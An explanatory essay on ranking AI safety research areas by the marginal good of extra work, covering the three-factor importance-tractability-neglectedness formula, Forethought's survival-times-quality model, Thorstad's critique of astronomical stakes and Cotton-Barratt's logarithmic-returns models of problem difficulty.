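# How to compare AI safety research areas by the good that extra work would do

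## What marginal value means for a research area

AI safety research is technical work that aims to stop AI systems from doing large unintended harm. By one count, about 600 people did this work full time in 2025. Their tasks varied widely. Some studied the insides of neural networks to see how they compute, while others proved theorems about how an ideal agent would decide. An altruistic funder who can pay for one more researcher, or an altruistic researcher who is free to choose a topic, wants the extra work to go where it will do the most good.

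A research area is a body of related problems that people can choose to work on. Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, takes a research field as the standard example and sets it apart from a single problem of unknown difficulty. An area holds many problems, so work on it can succeed in part, and it makes sense to ask what share of the area a given amount of work would solve. Six areas of AI safety come up repeatedly in comparisons of this kind:

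- Interpretability researchers look inside a trained model, break it into working parts and try to establish what each part computes.
- Robustness researchers try to build models that hold up against attackers and in rare situations, as Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, describe the area. One of their examples is a self-driving car that has to cope with a stop sign printed on a shirt.
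- Preference learning is the study of how an AI system can work out what people want from incomplete evidence, such as their choices and instructions.
- Dangerous-capability evaluation means testing whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or carry out long tasks without supervision.
- Multi-agent safety concerns what happens when many AI systems interact with one another and with people.
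- Agent foundations is the theory of what an agent is and how it should make decisions. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* lists among its topics bounded rationality (deciding well with limited computing power) and embedded agency (the position of an agent that is itself part of the world it reasons about).

These areas differ a lot in size. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 44 papers and posts under just one branch of interpretability, 10 under agent foundations and 5 under assistance games, a formal approach to preference learning. The counts are rough, because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and one reader found titles in a different entry that matched no real publication. Such errors probably don't account for the gap between 44 and 5.

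To compare areas, the chooser needs an altruistic objective, meaning a measure of how good an outcome is for everyone affected. Cotton-Barratt (2016), in a talk that likens doing good to prospecting, uses "gold" for whatever we truly value. Much of the reasoning about which area to choose is the same whatever the objective is, but the chooser must apply the same objective to every area.

The chooser also needs to consider what would have happened without the extra work. If a researcher proves a result that somebody else would have proved a month later, the world only gets the result a month sooner. The marginal value of an area is therefore the expected good done by one more unit of work there, given all the work already done and still to come.

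### Why the average misleads

It is easy to calculate average value by mistake when trying to estimate marginal value. A writer on the EA Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, was considering a career in AI safety and estimated the value of one person's career. The writer supposed that, if AI systems would otherwise end up pursuing goals nobody intended, the research community had a 10% chance of averting disaster. The writer then divided that chance by the number of people expected to be in the field, which gives the average value per person.

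That division gives the average contribution. As a commenter pointed out, the chance of success with 500 people is probably a good deal more than half the chance with 1,000, because the first 500 take the most promising problems. If one person out of the 1,000 left, the field would lose less than a thousandth of its chance of success.

Let $P(N)$ be the chance that $N$ researchers avert the disaster. The average value of a researcher is $P(N)/N$ and the marginal value is $P(N+1)-P(N)$. If $P(0)=0$ and each new researcher adds less than the one before, the marginal value is below the average.

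How far below depends on how fast returns fall. The writer accepted the objection and added a correction in which each successive researcher adds a fixed proportion less than the last. The answer to one question sets that proportion: how much would the field lose if it were half its size? Write $h$ for the share of the full chance of success that half the researchers would have reached on their own. For a large field the assumption gives

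$$\frac{\text{marginal value}}{\text{average value}}=\frac{x\,e^{-x}}{1-e^{-x}},\qquad x=2\ln\frac{h}{1-h}.$$

If half the people would achieve half as much, $x$ is zero and the ratio tends to 1, so one more researcher is worth about as much as the average one. As an example with invented figures, a field of 1,000 people might have the writer's 10% chance of averting disaster, so the average researcher accounts for a 1 in 10,000 chance. If half the field would have reached 70% of the full chance, the ratio is about 0.38 and one more researcher is worth about 1 in 26,000. Raising the 70% guess to 80% roughly halves that, to about 1 in 54,000.

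Another commenter thought all this fussy, partly because the field then had far fewer than 1,000 people, so a newcomer would be early and worth more than the average. But the commenter overlooked later arrivals, who would have taken on the easy problems if the early recruit had stayed away. The world would then have missed roughly the last slice of work. An early recruit is worth more if early work draws other people in, or if time runs out before the others arrive, but somebody has to argue for that separately.

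Nobody knows the shape of the returns curve with confidence. The same commenter made the better point that returns can also rise over some range. One brilliant person might have no real chance of finishing a research programme that an organisation built around the same ideas could finish. In that case, the next recruit adds more than the earlier ones did on average.

Using average value in place of marginal value probably distorts a ranking of areas, because the error is unlikely to be the same size in each. In an old, crowded area, the average includes easy discoveries that other people made years ago and a newcomer can't make again. In a nearly empty area, the average and marginal values may still be close. Ranking by averages therefore favours areas with strong past results.

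### The three-factor formula

Few people can say directly how much good one more researcher would do, so they break the question up. The usual method comes from the funder Coefficient Giving. The careers charity 80,000 Hours developed it further, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the version with exact definitions. It is a product of three ratios:

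$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}}=\frac{\text{good done}}{\%\text{ of problem solved}}\times\frac{\%\text{ of problem solved}}{\%\text{ increase in resources}}\times\frac{\%\text{ increase in resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

The three ratios are called importance, tractability and neglectedness (80,000 Hours calls the first two "scale" and "solvability"). When they are multiplied, "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel and leave good done per extra dollar. The same calculation works with researchers in place of dollars. In a field of 600 people, one more researcher is an increase of about 0.17%.

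Importance measures how good it would be to solve the whole problem. For tractability, 80,000 Hours used to give a qualitative score and now asks what share of the problem would be solved by doubling the resources spent on it. Doubling might remove 10% to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, and perhaps 1% where it is slow. These are expected shares, so a 10% chance of solving the whole problem counts the same as certainly solving a tenth of it. This convention is necessary for research because much of it either works or doesn't.

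A little calculus makes it plainer what the split achieves. Let $I$ be the good from solving the whole problem, $p(r)$ the share solved with total resources $r$, and $R$ the resources at present. Then

$$\text{marginal value}=I\,p'(R)=I\times\big[R\,p'(R)\big]\times\frac{1}{R}.$$

Tractability is the term in square brackets and neglectedness is $1/R$, so an area's marginal value already includes its neglectedness. Someone who could estimate $p'(R)$ directly would not need neglectedness at all, and critics of the framework have asked why anyone should multiply by $R$ and then divide by it. The best answer is that hardly anyone can estimate what share of interpretability another $1,000 would solve, but a person who knows the area can at least argue about what twice as many researchers would get done.

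The split also brings a risk of double counting. People ordinarily call a problem tractable if a given sum of money buys a lot of progress on it. But the same sum buys more progress in an uncrowded area, so this everyday sense of tractability already includes neglectedness, and multiplying by neglectedness counts it twice. 80,000 Hours mentions this as a fault of the informal version. The exact definitions remove the problem as long as people keep to them when they fill in the numbers.

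The formula can't be used for an area that nobody works on, because the first dollar is an infinite percentage increase. The chooser has to estimate the effect of a first small team directly.

### Two areas compared

All the numbers in this example are invented. Area A is large and well established. Area B is less important, and doubling the effort there would solve a smaller share of it.

| | Area A | Area B |
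|---|---|---|
| Good from solving the whole area | 100 units | 30 units |
| Share solved by doubling the researchers | 10% | 5% |
| Researchers at present | 400 | 20 |
| Good per 1% of the area solved | 1 | 0.3 |
| % solved per 1% more researchers | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| % increase from one more researcher | 0.25 | 5 |
| Good from one more researcher | 0.025 | 0.075 |

The extra researcher does three times as much good in B, although A is more important and more tractable, because adding one person to B's 20 researchers increases the effort there by 5%, while adding one to A's 400 increases it by only 0.25%.

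If each doubling of B's researchers keeps solving 5% of the problem, B loses its lead once it has 60 researchers, so the table supports sending the next person to B but not the next hundred. The area with fewer researchers also isn't always the better choice. If doubling the number of researchers in A solved more than 30% of its problem, one more researcher would do more good in A, even with twenty times as many people already there.

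The tractability row estimates the effect of the first 1% by dividing the effect of a doubling by 100. This is slightly too low, because returns fall during the doubling. If returns fall along the same kind of curve in both areas, both estimates are low by the same proportion and the areas' order doesn't change.

### What the formula takes for granted

Anyone who ranks research areas this way relies on a number of assumptions that the multiplication hides.

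- The units of good are the same in each area. If someone scores interpretability by how far it lowers the risk of human extinction and preference learning by how satisfied users are, the two products have no common scale.
- A guess about the next doubling is a fair guide to the next researcher. Cotton-Barratt argues that expected benefits often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources, so that each doubling adds about the same. A project that yields nothing until it reaches a certain size breaks this pattern.
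- The extra researcher really is extra. If another funder would have hired the same person for the same work, or if one grant leads others to withdraw theirs, the total grows by less than one.
- Dates make no difference. The formula contains no calendar, and a result that comes too late for the systems it was meant to make safe scores the same as one that comes in time.
- Solving more of the problem is always good. Yet a safety result can also help developers build more dangerous systems, or reassure people who ought to be worried.
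- The areas are independent of one another. In practice a better tool for looking inside models may make an evaluation more trustworthy, and part of its value then shows up in an area other than its own.
- The boundaries of each area are fixed. 80,000 Hours warns that a well-chosen narrow problem tends to look better than a broad one. Preference learning shows how far this can go. Drawn narrowly around assistance games, it is tiny. Drawn to include the company teams that adjust models after their initial training, partly by using human ratings of their answers, it takes in a workforce that the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* puts at more than 500 people.
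- One researcher is much like another. 80,000 Hours reckons that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, and the same person may be excellent in one area and useless in another.
- The chooser can say what solving the area would mean, and can estimate the three factors well enough for the result to be worth having. 80,000 Hours wants roughly a hundredfold gap between two problems before it is reasonably confident which is better to work on. The gap between A and B was threefold.

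## What the research is supposed to achieve

The three-factor formula begins with the good that would come from solving a whole area, so anyone who uses it has to decide what counts as good. AI safety researchers differ on this: some want fewer accidents from AI systems, and others want humanity to survive the century. An area can rank near the top for one of these goals and near the bottom for the other.

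The value of robustness research depends on what it is supposed to achieve. A self-driving car that ignores the stop sign on somebody's shirt will cause fewer crashes. But in 2020, Andrew Critch, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, scored ten research areas for how much they help to prevent human extinction and comparable disasters, and he gave robustness to changing conditions 1 out of 10 and interpretability 8. Critch calls the scores "entirely subjective", but robustness scored low because he was rating the areas on preventing such disasters, not on preventing harms like car crashes.

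### Safety, alignment and existential safety

Critch thinks that people muddle their priorities by treating three terms as near-synonyms. He defines them as follows:

- AI safety means getting AI systems to avoid risks, whatever their size. It covers self-driving cars as well as machines far more intelligent than people.
- AI alignment means getting an AI system to do, or try to do, what a person or institution wants. If the system tries, Critch calls it intent alignment, and if it succeeds, impact alignment.
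- AI existential safety means preventing AI from posing risks comparable in moral weight to human extinction, or greater.

Existential safety is a special case of safety. Alignment is a separate concept, because its definition doesn't mention risk. A system that helps its user do something terrible is still aligned if it does exactly what the user intended.

Critch describes most alignment research as dealing with one person and one AI system. He thinks this is a sensible first step but not enough to secure existential safety, because the world will contain many people, institutions and AI systems. Each system might do what its owner wants while the owners compete, and the result might be one that none of them chose. Critch sees a precedent in the researchers who made AI more capable. They also saw their work as a step towards safe and useful products, and he thinks they gave too little thought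 to what would happen once society had it.

Scale alone makes the problem harder. Critch imagines people carrying out some AI-related operation a million times. To be even 55% sure that none of the million leads to disaster, they need to be about 99.99994% sure of each one. Even if each operation is 99.99% safe, the chance that all million are safe is about $e^{-100}$, or effectively zero, assuming the failures are independent.

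Critch thinks technical research helps by strengthening government and public pressure on AI companies. He expects people to demand, for example, that AI systems be fair or that companies explain what their systems do. Companies can call a demand impossible if the technique for meeting it is ten years away, but that excuse is much weaker if researchers have already published the technique. This is why he gives high scores to interpretability, accountability and computational social choice (the study of algorithms that combine many people's preferences into one decision).

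The argument shows that alignment isn't enough, but it doesn't show that another alignment researcher would do little good. Extra alignment work could still be the most useful work to add, even if it isn't sufficient. If very competent AI systems might pursue things that nobody wants, giving developers better control over what the systems pursue lowers that risk, whatever other risks remain. Aligned systems could even help people negotiate the agreements that Critch thinks are missing. A person who gives preference learning 1 out of 10, as Critch does, has to believe that most of the danger lies elsewhere, or that companies would solve this part of the problem anyway.

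### Four targets

Reducing severe accidents is the most measurable goal, because accidents happen and people can count the deaths, add up the damage, and check a few years later whether the research helped. Anyone choosing this goal still has to decide how bad an accident must be to count, as a 2025 expert survey did when it set a threshold of harm. Work on accidents may also help with larger dangers, but only if the methods work for those too. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) warns that a technique that works on present systems but fails on more powerful ones could give people a false sense of security.

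Critch and Krueger chose human extinction as the outcome to avoid when they examined 29 research directions. Extinction is fairly concrete, and almost everyone agrees that it would be bad, so researchers can discuss it without first agreeing on what a good future looks like. Many writers use the broader target of existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of most of the future's value. This also covers a future where AI systems seize control and keep people alive but powerless. However, it is less concrete because it depends on a view of what the future could be worth.

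William MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, argues that people who care about the long run should also try to improve the futures in which humanity survives. He thinks a future could be wonderful by present standards and still fall far short of what was possible. This work includes preventing a small group from using AI to take power, deciding what rights digital beings should have, and giving AI systems good values of their own as well as making them accept correction. Hardly any of it reduces accidents, and most of it would not affect whether humanity survives.

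Others want above all to prevent extreme suffering. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) argues that human survival need not bring utopia, and that futures in which humans die out could differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. On this view, if misaligned AI replaced humanity and spread through space, it would matter a great deal whether what it built could suffer. Such dangers are usually called s-risks, short for suffering risks. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts them by cause into side effects of large projects with other goals, deliberate harm by powerful agents, and suffering that arises without anyone's involvement. The risk of deliberate harm is probably a reason to give multi-agent safety more weight, since threats and retaliation need at least two parties.

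*Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* points out that many moral views give reasons to prevent vast disasters whose victims are very badly off. These views differ over how much happiness would make up for the suffering, which affects whether they count survival itself as good.

### Survival times the value of the future

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) puts survival and quality into one small model. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to a world with advanced AI. Let $S$ be the chance that humanity gets through this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future almost worthless. Let $F$ be the expected value of the future if it does, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. If the futures after a catastrophe count as zero, the expected value is

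$$V = S \times F.$$

Humanity also has to survive the centuries after this one. Forethought assumes that no action taken now can change the odds of that, so the odds multiply the value of every option by the same number and can be left out of the comparison.

MacAskill's illustrative figures are $S=0.8$ and $F=0.1$. Raising $S$ by one percentage point then adds $0.01\times0.1=0.001$, while raising $F$ by one point adds $0.01\times0.8=0.008$, or eight times as much. Raising $S$ adds less because the future it makes more likely is only a tenth as good as it could be, whereas an improvement in that future has an 80% chance of being realised. On these numbers, raising $F$ from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the whole 20% risk of catastrophe.

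The table shows how this can change a ranking. All its numbers are invented, including the units of suffering. Each column gives the effect of adding ten researchers to one area. The fourth area is the study of which values AI systems should have.

| | Robustness | Interpretability | Multi-agent safety | Values for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe accidents prevented | 20 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Points added to $S$ | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0 |
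| Points added to $F$ | 0 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| Points added to $S\times F$ | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.00036 | 0.0008 |
| Units of extreme suffering prevented | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Robustness ranks first if the aim is fewer accidents, interpretability if it is survival, and multi-agent safety if it is less suffering. The study of AI values does nothing for survival but ranks first on $S\times F$, with twice the score of interpretability. A reader who agrees with every number here could still defend sending the ten people to any of these four areas, depending on the aim.

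The reversal depends on $F$ being low. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) say in *No Easy Eutopia* that if survival would very likely lead to a near-best future, there is more to gain from ensuring survival. With $S=0.6$ and $F=0.9$, raising $S$ by one percentage point adds 0.009, while raising $F$ by one point adds 0.006.

Readers can test whether 0.1 is believable by using the kind of gamble with which *No easy eutopia* defines amounts of value. A future worth 0.1 is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of early extinction. Many people would refuse to swap a pleasant, secure future for that gamble. If they would still refuse after thinking hard about how good the best future could be, they should use a much higher $F$, and most of the advantage of working on $F$ disappears.

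The value of $F$ might also be negative. Suppose, for illustration, that a surviving future holds 10 units of happiness and 2 of suffering. Weighing the two equally gives a total of 8, but someone who counts each unit of suffering more than five times as heavily as a unit of happiness gets a negative total. For that person, any work that only raises $S$ does harm. Forethought assumes that $F$ is positive, so its comparison doesn't cover this case.

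Futures full of suffering also fit awkwardly into the model. Forethought counts a future as a failure to survive only if its value is very close to zero. An AI takeover that created vast suffering would have a value far below zero, so it would count as survival with a very negative $F$, and preventing it would count as improving the quality of the future. MacAskill accepts this and classes s-risks as a matter of the future's quality, but someone choosing a research area will overlook them if they take "work on $F$" to mean making good futures better.

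### Does a point on $F$ cost as much as a point on $S$?

The factor of eight applies to gains of equal size and does not include their cost. If a point on $F$ costs more than eight times as much as a point on $S$, the money should go to survival.

Forethought's estimate uses the three factors. Completely solving the problem of poor futures would add $0.8\times0.9=0.72$, and removing all risk to survival would add $0.2\times0.1=0.02$, so $F$ is 36 times as important. The ratio is 36 rather than 8 because closing 1% of the gap in $F$ adds 0.9 points to it, while closing 1% of the gap in $S$ adds only 0.2. Forethought then guesses that work on $F$ is 10 to 100 times more neglected and 10 to 100 times less tractable, and treats these differences as roughly cancelling out.

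The two guesses cancel if they sit at the same place in their ranges. If one is at 10 and the other at 100, a factor of ten remains in either direction, so the advantage of $F$ could be anywhere from 3.6 to 360. At the cautious end of Forethought's range, where $S$ is 0.65 and $F$ is 0.5, the importance ratio is only 1.9 and the final answer could be anywhere from 0.19 to 19. So even on Forethought's figures, a reasonable person could put survival first.

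The argument that work on $F$ is neglected also partly undermines the argument that it is tractable. US officials value a statistical life at about $10 million. On that basis, Forethought estimates that Americans would be willing to pay more than $1 trillion for a cut of a tenth of a percentage point in the risk of a catastrophe that kills them all. Demand for the good use of distant galaxies is far smaller. Survival will therefore attract more money as the dangers become obvious, which makes work on $F$ relatively neglected. But an advocate for survival only has to tell people about a danger they already care about, while an advocate for $F$ has to make them care. A company can also spend more on alignment without anyone's permission, but rights for AI systems and rules for space need laws, perhaps international ones.

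*But is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, a forum post on MacAskill's programme, raises the more basic objection that the set of possible futures is open-ended and poorly understood, and that many interventions would help in some plausible futures and do damage in others. Suppose a project moves $F$ by one point but could move it in either direction. If the chance that it raises $F$ is $p$, the expected change is $2p-1$ points. With $p=0.55$ that is a tenth of a point, worth 0.0008, which is less than the 0.001 from a certain one-point gain on $S$. The eightfold advantage of $F$ over $S$ is gone once $p$ falls below about 0.56. Survival work can backfire too, so a fair comparison has to include uncertainty about the direction of both effects. But people are more often unable to say which way a project would move $F$, because nobody expects to observe the result.

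MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his view. Forethought's best reply is that work against AI takeover also looked hopeless a decade or so earlier, with almost nowhere to work or donate, until research and new organisations made it tractable. This history is a good reason to fund some exploratory work. It is weaker evidence about how much work it takes to raise $F$ by a point, because people are more likely to remember fields that became tractable than fields that never did.

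### When the size of the stake cancels

It would be convenient to rank areas without knowing how much the future is worth. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, does this by comparing only work that reduces existential risk. For a risk $X$, let $p(X)$ be the chance that humanity has to face it and $m(X)$ the chance that one more unit of work solves it. If averting the catastrophe is worth $W$, the comparison between risks $A$ and $B$ is

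$$\frac{p(A)\,m(A)\,W}{p(B)\,m(B)\,W}=\frac{p(A)\,m(A)}{p(B)\,m(B)}.$$

The stake $W$ cancels, so a person who thinks the future will hold ten billion lives and a person who thinks it will hold a trillion trillion can agree on how to rank the two areas. This helps with comparisons within AI safety, because most of the large disagreements about the long-run future are about the size of $W$.

It stops working when the areas change different outcomes. In an invented example, area A lowers the chance of extinction this century by one in a billion, and area B prevents accidents that would kill 50 people. B is better if the stake is the 8 billion people now alive, because A then saves 8 lives in expectation, but A is better if the stake is a trillion lives, because it then saves 1,000. So the chooser can't rank A and B without putting some number on $W$.

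It also stops working when both areas reduce existential risk but lead to different kinds of survival. Forethought gives an example with two equally likely states of the world. In a well-run world the risk of catastrophe is 2% and $F$ is 19%. In a badly run world the risk is 38% and $F$ is 1%. Now suppose that somebody's work averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Catastrophes are 19 times as likely in the badly run world, so the chance that this is where the rescue took place is 95%, and the expected value of the rescued future is

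$$0.95\times1\%+0.05\times19\%=1.9\%.$$

Forethought compares this with an overall $F$ of 10% and concludes that a point of survival is worth about a fifth of what it seemed. The gap in this example is actually slightly larger. The 10% is a plain average of the two states, but $F$ is defined as the average over worlds that survive, and well-run worlds are more likely to survive. The average over surviving worlds is 12%, so the rescued future is worth about a sixth of $F$.

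This correction would also cancel if every area rescued the same mix of worlds, but there is little reason to expect that. A last-minute method for catching a treacherous AI system probably does most of its good in worlds where people were careless. Better ways for rival developers to make and check agreements may do more in worlds that already have some capacity to cooperate, and may also improve what comes afterwards. An AI system that obeys one company perfectly might prevent a takeover by machines but leave that company in charge of everybody. All of these raise $S$. If $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the values of the survival that each area brings about, the ratio keeps the term $W_A/W_B$. In Forethought's example, the two worlds differ in value by a factor of 19.

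The correlation might run the other way, making rescued worlds better than average. If algorithms can get far more out of a given amount of computing than people now suspect, dangerous AI will arrive sooner, but a civilization that survives it will also be able to do more with its resources. Forethought thinks this effect is weaker but admits that the point is debatable.

### Is the stake astronomical?

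The case for putting existential risk far above accidents rests on $W$ being enormous, and the philosopher David Thorstad has attacked it at that point. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human existence is worth $v$, and in each one there is the same risk $r$ of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

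$$v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i=\frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, which is in line with some well-known estimates, the future is worth only as much as four centuries, because humanity will probably die out before it can enjoy much more.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$ and has no effect on later centuries. The chance of survival goes up by $fr$. Surviving this century brings the century itself and everything after it, which together are worth $v/r$. Multiply them and the $r$ disappears:

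$$fr\times\frac{v}{r}=fv.$$

In this model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 18% or from 2% to 1.8%. A higher risk does not make prevention more valuable, although people often suppose it does. The same proportional cut removes more risk when the risk is high, but the future it protects is shorter by exactly the same factor. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century.

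The later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, considers several ways to defend the claim that the stakes are astronomical. One is that later centuries may be better than this one. If value grows in proportion to time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20%, is still worth only half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. Another defence is that the action may lower risk permanently. Cutting risk by a tenth in every century, from the same 20%, is worth five-ninths as much as the present century.

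The best reply is that the present is a time of perils: risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives. Suppose the risk is 20% in each of the next two centuries and then drops to 0.01% per century. The same 10% cut is now worth 160 centuries. Thorstad accepts the arithmetic but doubts the premise. The dangerous period has to be short, because if it lasts 20 centuries, the cut is worth only 3. And if new technology is the reason risk is high, it is odd to expect even more powerful technology to make it low. The usual answer is that humanity will grow wiser or more united. But uniting the world under one actor could make that actor care about the risk at most about twenty times as much as a nation with 5% of the world's people does now, and Thorstad thinks the risk has to fall by a much larger factor.

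He leaves one version of the reply unanswered, the one that matters most for AI safety. Advanced AI might itself end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. If that happened by the end of this century and later risk was 0.01%, the formula would make a 10% cut worth 200 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if risk stays at 20% for good. This is a serious reply, but a single authority strong enough to end all other dangers is also the concentration of power that MacAskill wants to prevent, so the same development could bring a long future and a low $F$.

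None of this changes the ranking of two areas that cut the same risk in the same century. Both get the same multiplier, whether a 10% cut is worth a tenth of a century or 200 centuries.

The level of extinction risk in future centuries does matter when one of the areas prevents accidents. In the earlier example, area A lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion and area B saved 50 people. If a century counts as 10 billion lives, again an invented figure, and risk stays at 20% per century, surviving this century is worth five centuries, or 50 billion lives. A then saves 50 lives in expectation, the same as B. Someone who expects AI to end the time of perils would instead value A thousands of times more than B.

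In Thorstad's model, the value of work in an area also depends on how long its effects last. Forethought's assumption about later centuries rules out such differences. At 20% risk, cutting the risk by a tenth for ever is worth about 5.6 times as much as cutting it by a tenth for one century, and at 2% risk it is worth about 56 times as much. Very few research results will still be lowering risk in a million years, but an area could produce inspection methods or institutions that work for several centuries. In the constant-risk model, removing the risk entirely for $N$ centuries is worth $N$ times as much as removing it for one.

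## How the chance of success changes with more work

An extra researcher contributes only by making a solution more likely or bringing it sooner. For some kinds of work, that contribution is easy to estimate. We can work out roughly what it would cost to give every child a laptop, and a proofreader who has done twenty pages knows about how long the whole book will take. Research is harder to estimate. For example, Cotton-Barratt thinks we don't know, even to within a factor of ten, how hard it would be to write down a concrete description of human values. In 2014 he built a simple model for choosing between problems like this.

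### One problem of unknown difficulty

In the model, researchers solve a problem as soon as the total work on it reaches a threshold $D$, and any less work produces nothing. This suits a question that needs answering only once. The number of sub-questions already answered is a poor guide to how much work remains, because a single unanswered one may account for nearly all the difficulty.

$D$ is fixed but unknown, so anyone choosing between research areas has to assign probabilities to its possible values. Cotton-Barratt suggests a test for deep ignorance, which is that for every amount $X$, the chance that $D$ lies between $X$ and $10X$ is at most 30%. A distribution that passes this test must span more than three factors of ten. On a logarithmic scale, it probably has a broad, smooth peak. Cotton-Barratt approximates it with a distribution that is flat on that scale between $x$, the least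 work that might be enough, and $y$, the most that might be necessary. In his illustration, the approximation is never off by much more than a factor of two over the central range.

A flat box gives every doubling of work the same chance of success. The chance that $z$ units of work are enough is the share of the box's width that lies to the left of $z$:

$$P(D\le z)=\frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}.$$

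If $x$ is 1 researcher-year and $y$ is 10,000 (invented figures), the box covers four factors of ten, and each adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. The chance is therefore 50% by 100 researcher-years and 75% by 1,000.

The derivative, $1/(z\ln(y/x))$, is the chance that the next unit of work solves the problem, as judged before anyone has started. But by the time a funder asks whether to add a researcher, other people have usually worked on the problem for a while and failed. If they would have recognised a solution, $D$ must be greater than $z$. The part of the box to the left of $z$ has gone, and the chooser has to scale up the rest so that it adds to 1. The chance of getting as far as $z$ without success was $\ln(y/z)/\ln(y/x)$. Dividing by it gives

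$$\frac{1}{z\ln(y/x)}\div\frac{\ln(y/z)}{\ln(y/x)}=\frac{1}{z\,\ln(y/z)}.$$

The lower limit $x$ no longer appears, so people who disagree about how easy the problem might have been can still agree on what the next researcher would add. In the three-factor formula, $1/z$ is neglectedness and $1/\ln(y/z)$ is tractability.

### What crowding costs

If $y$ stays at 10,000 researcher-years, then after 100 researcher-years without success, the next one has a chance of $1/(100\ln 100)$, or about 0.22%, of solving the problem. After 1,000, the chance is $1/(1{,}000\ln 10)$, or about 0.043%. Ten times as much work reduces the chance by a factor of five. The reduction is less than a factor of ten because the extra failures also rule out half of the remaining range on a log scale, so the same total probability is spread over half the width.

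The upper limit $y$ is a guess, but it matters little here. Raising it tenfold, to 100,000, lowers the chance at $z=100$ from 0.22% to 0.14%, a factor of 1.5. The effect grows as $z$ gets closer to $y$, and at $z=5{,}000$ the same change lowers the chance by a factor of more than four. Past about 3,700 researcher-years ($y/e$), the formula makes each further researcher more likely to succeed than the last, because it assumes that the solution must be found before 10,000. Anyone who reaches that point without success should probably raise $y$ before hiring more researchers.

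A Pareto distribution avoids the hard upper edge. It comes from assuming that people know nothing at all about the scale of the problem and then learning that $z$ units of work have failed. The chance that the next unit succeeds is

$$\frac{\alpha}{z},$$

where a smaller $\alpha$ means a harder problem. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, had already used this distribution for the wait until researchers can see a clear path to AGI, or artificial general intelligence. One of their justifications imagines a constant but unknown rate of success, which people revise downwards as failures accumulate. If belief about the rate starts as a gamma distribution, a common choice for unknown rates, its expected value after $z$ units of failure is $\alpha/(b+z)$, where $b$ is a constant set by the starting belief. For large $z$ that is nearly $\alpha/z$.

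The table sets $\alpha$ at 0.217 so that the Pareto version agrees with the first box at $z=100$.

| Belief about difficulty | Chance per researcher-year after 100 | After 1,000 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box with $y=10{,}000$ | 0.22% | 0.043% | 5 times |
| Box with $y=100{,}000$ | 0.14% | 0.022% | 6.7 times |
| Pareto with $\alpha=0.217$ | 0.22% | 0.022% | 10 times |

All three have the factor $1/z$, which mostly determines their values. Cotton-Barratt prefers the box because people find it easier to guess the most work a problem could need than to guess $\alpha$.

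A funder who uses a single best guess of the difficulty instead of a distribution can badly misjudge the chance of success. Suppose researchers have spent 1,000 researcher-years on the problem without success and a funder can add 200. If the funder's best guess is that the problem needs 1,100, the grant looks certain to solve it, but the first box gives a chance of $\ln(1.2)/\ln(10)$, or about 8%. finm (2024) warns against this overconfidence in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, and it gets worse as the uncertainty widens. A best guess can also make a funder too pessimistic. If the best guess were 5,000, the grant would look useless, though it would still have the same 8% chance.

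In the model, $z$ is all the work ever done in an area, but surveys of AI safety usually report how many people work there now. If two areas have grown exponentially at the same rate, their past work is proportional to their present size, so either measure can be used to compare them. Otherwise the two measures can rank areas differently. For example, 20 people who have worked on a problem for 30 years have put in 600 researcher-years, while 100 people who all started two years ago have put in 200. Someone who used headcount to find the problem with less past work would wrongly choose the first.

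### From one problem to a whole field

Cotton-Barratt claims that returns to a whole research area will also be roughly logarithmic over a wide range. He calls this the "law of logarithmic returns", using "law" loosely, as in Moore's law. He expects the logarithm to describe what actually happens in a field, whereas for a single problem it describes what people should expect before they know how hard the problem is.

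Cotton-Barratt assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several factors of ten, that harder problems aren't systematically more or less valuable, and that no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest. In a hypothetical field, ten problems take 1 researcher-year each, ten take 10 and ten take 100, and all thirty are equally valuable. Researchers who start with the easiest spend 10 researcher-years on the first group, 100 on the second and 1,000 on the third, and get the same benefit from each group.

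Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy. The strategy that assumes the least knowledge is to divide effort equally among all unsolved problems, and Cotton-Barratt modelled this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Under logarithmic returns, the marginal value after 1,000 units of work should be a fifth of what it was after 200. In the spreadsheet it was about a quarter. Doubling the work to 2,000 units should have halved the marginal value but only divided it by 1.4, because by then 81 of the problems were solved and all the effort went to the rest. With 200 problems, the same doubling divided it by 1.9. Cotton-Barratt suspects that even this small departure from logarithmic returns is an artefact, since in most real fields the list of open questions gets longer as people work.

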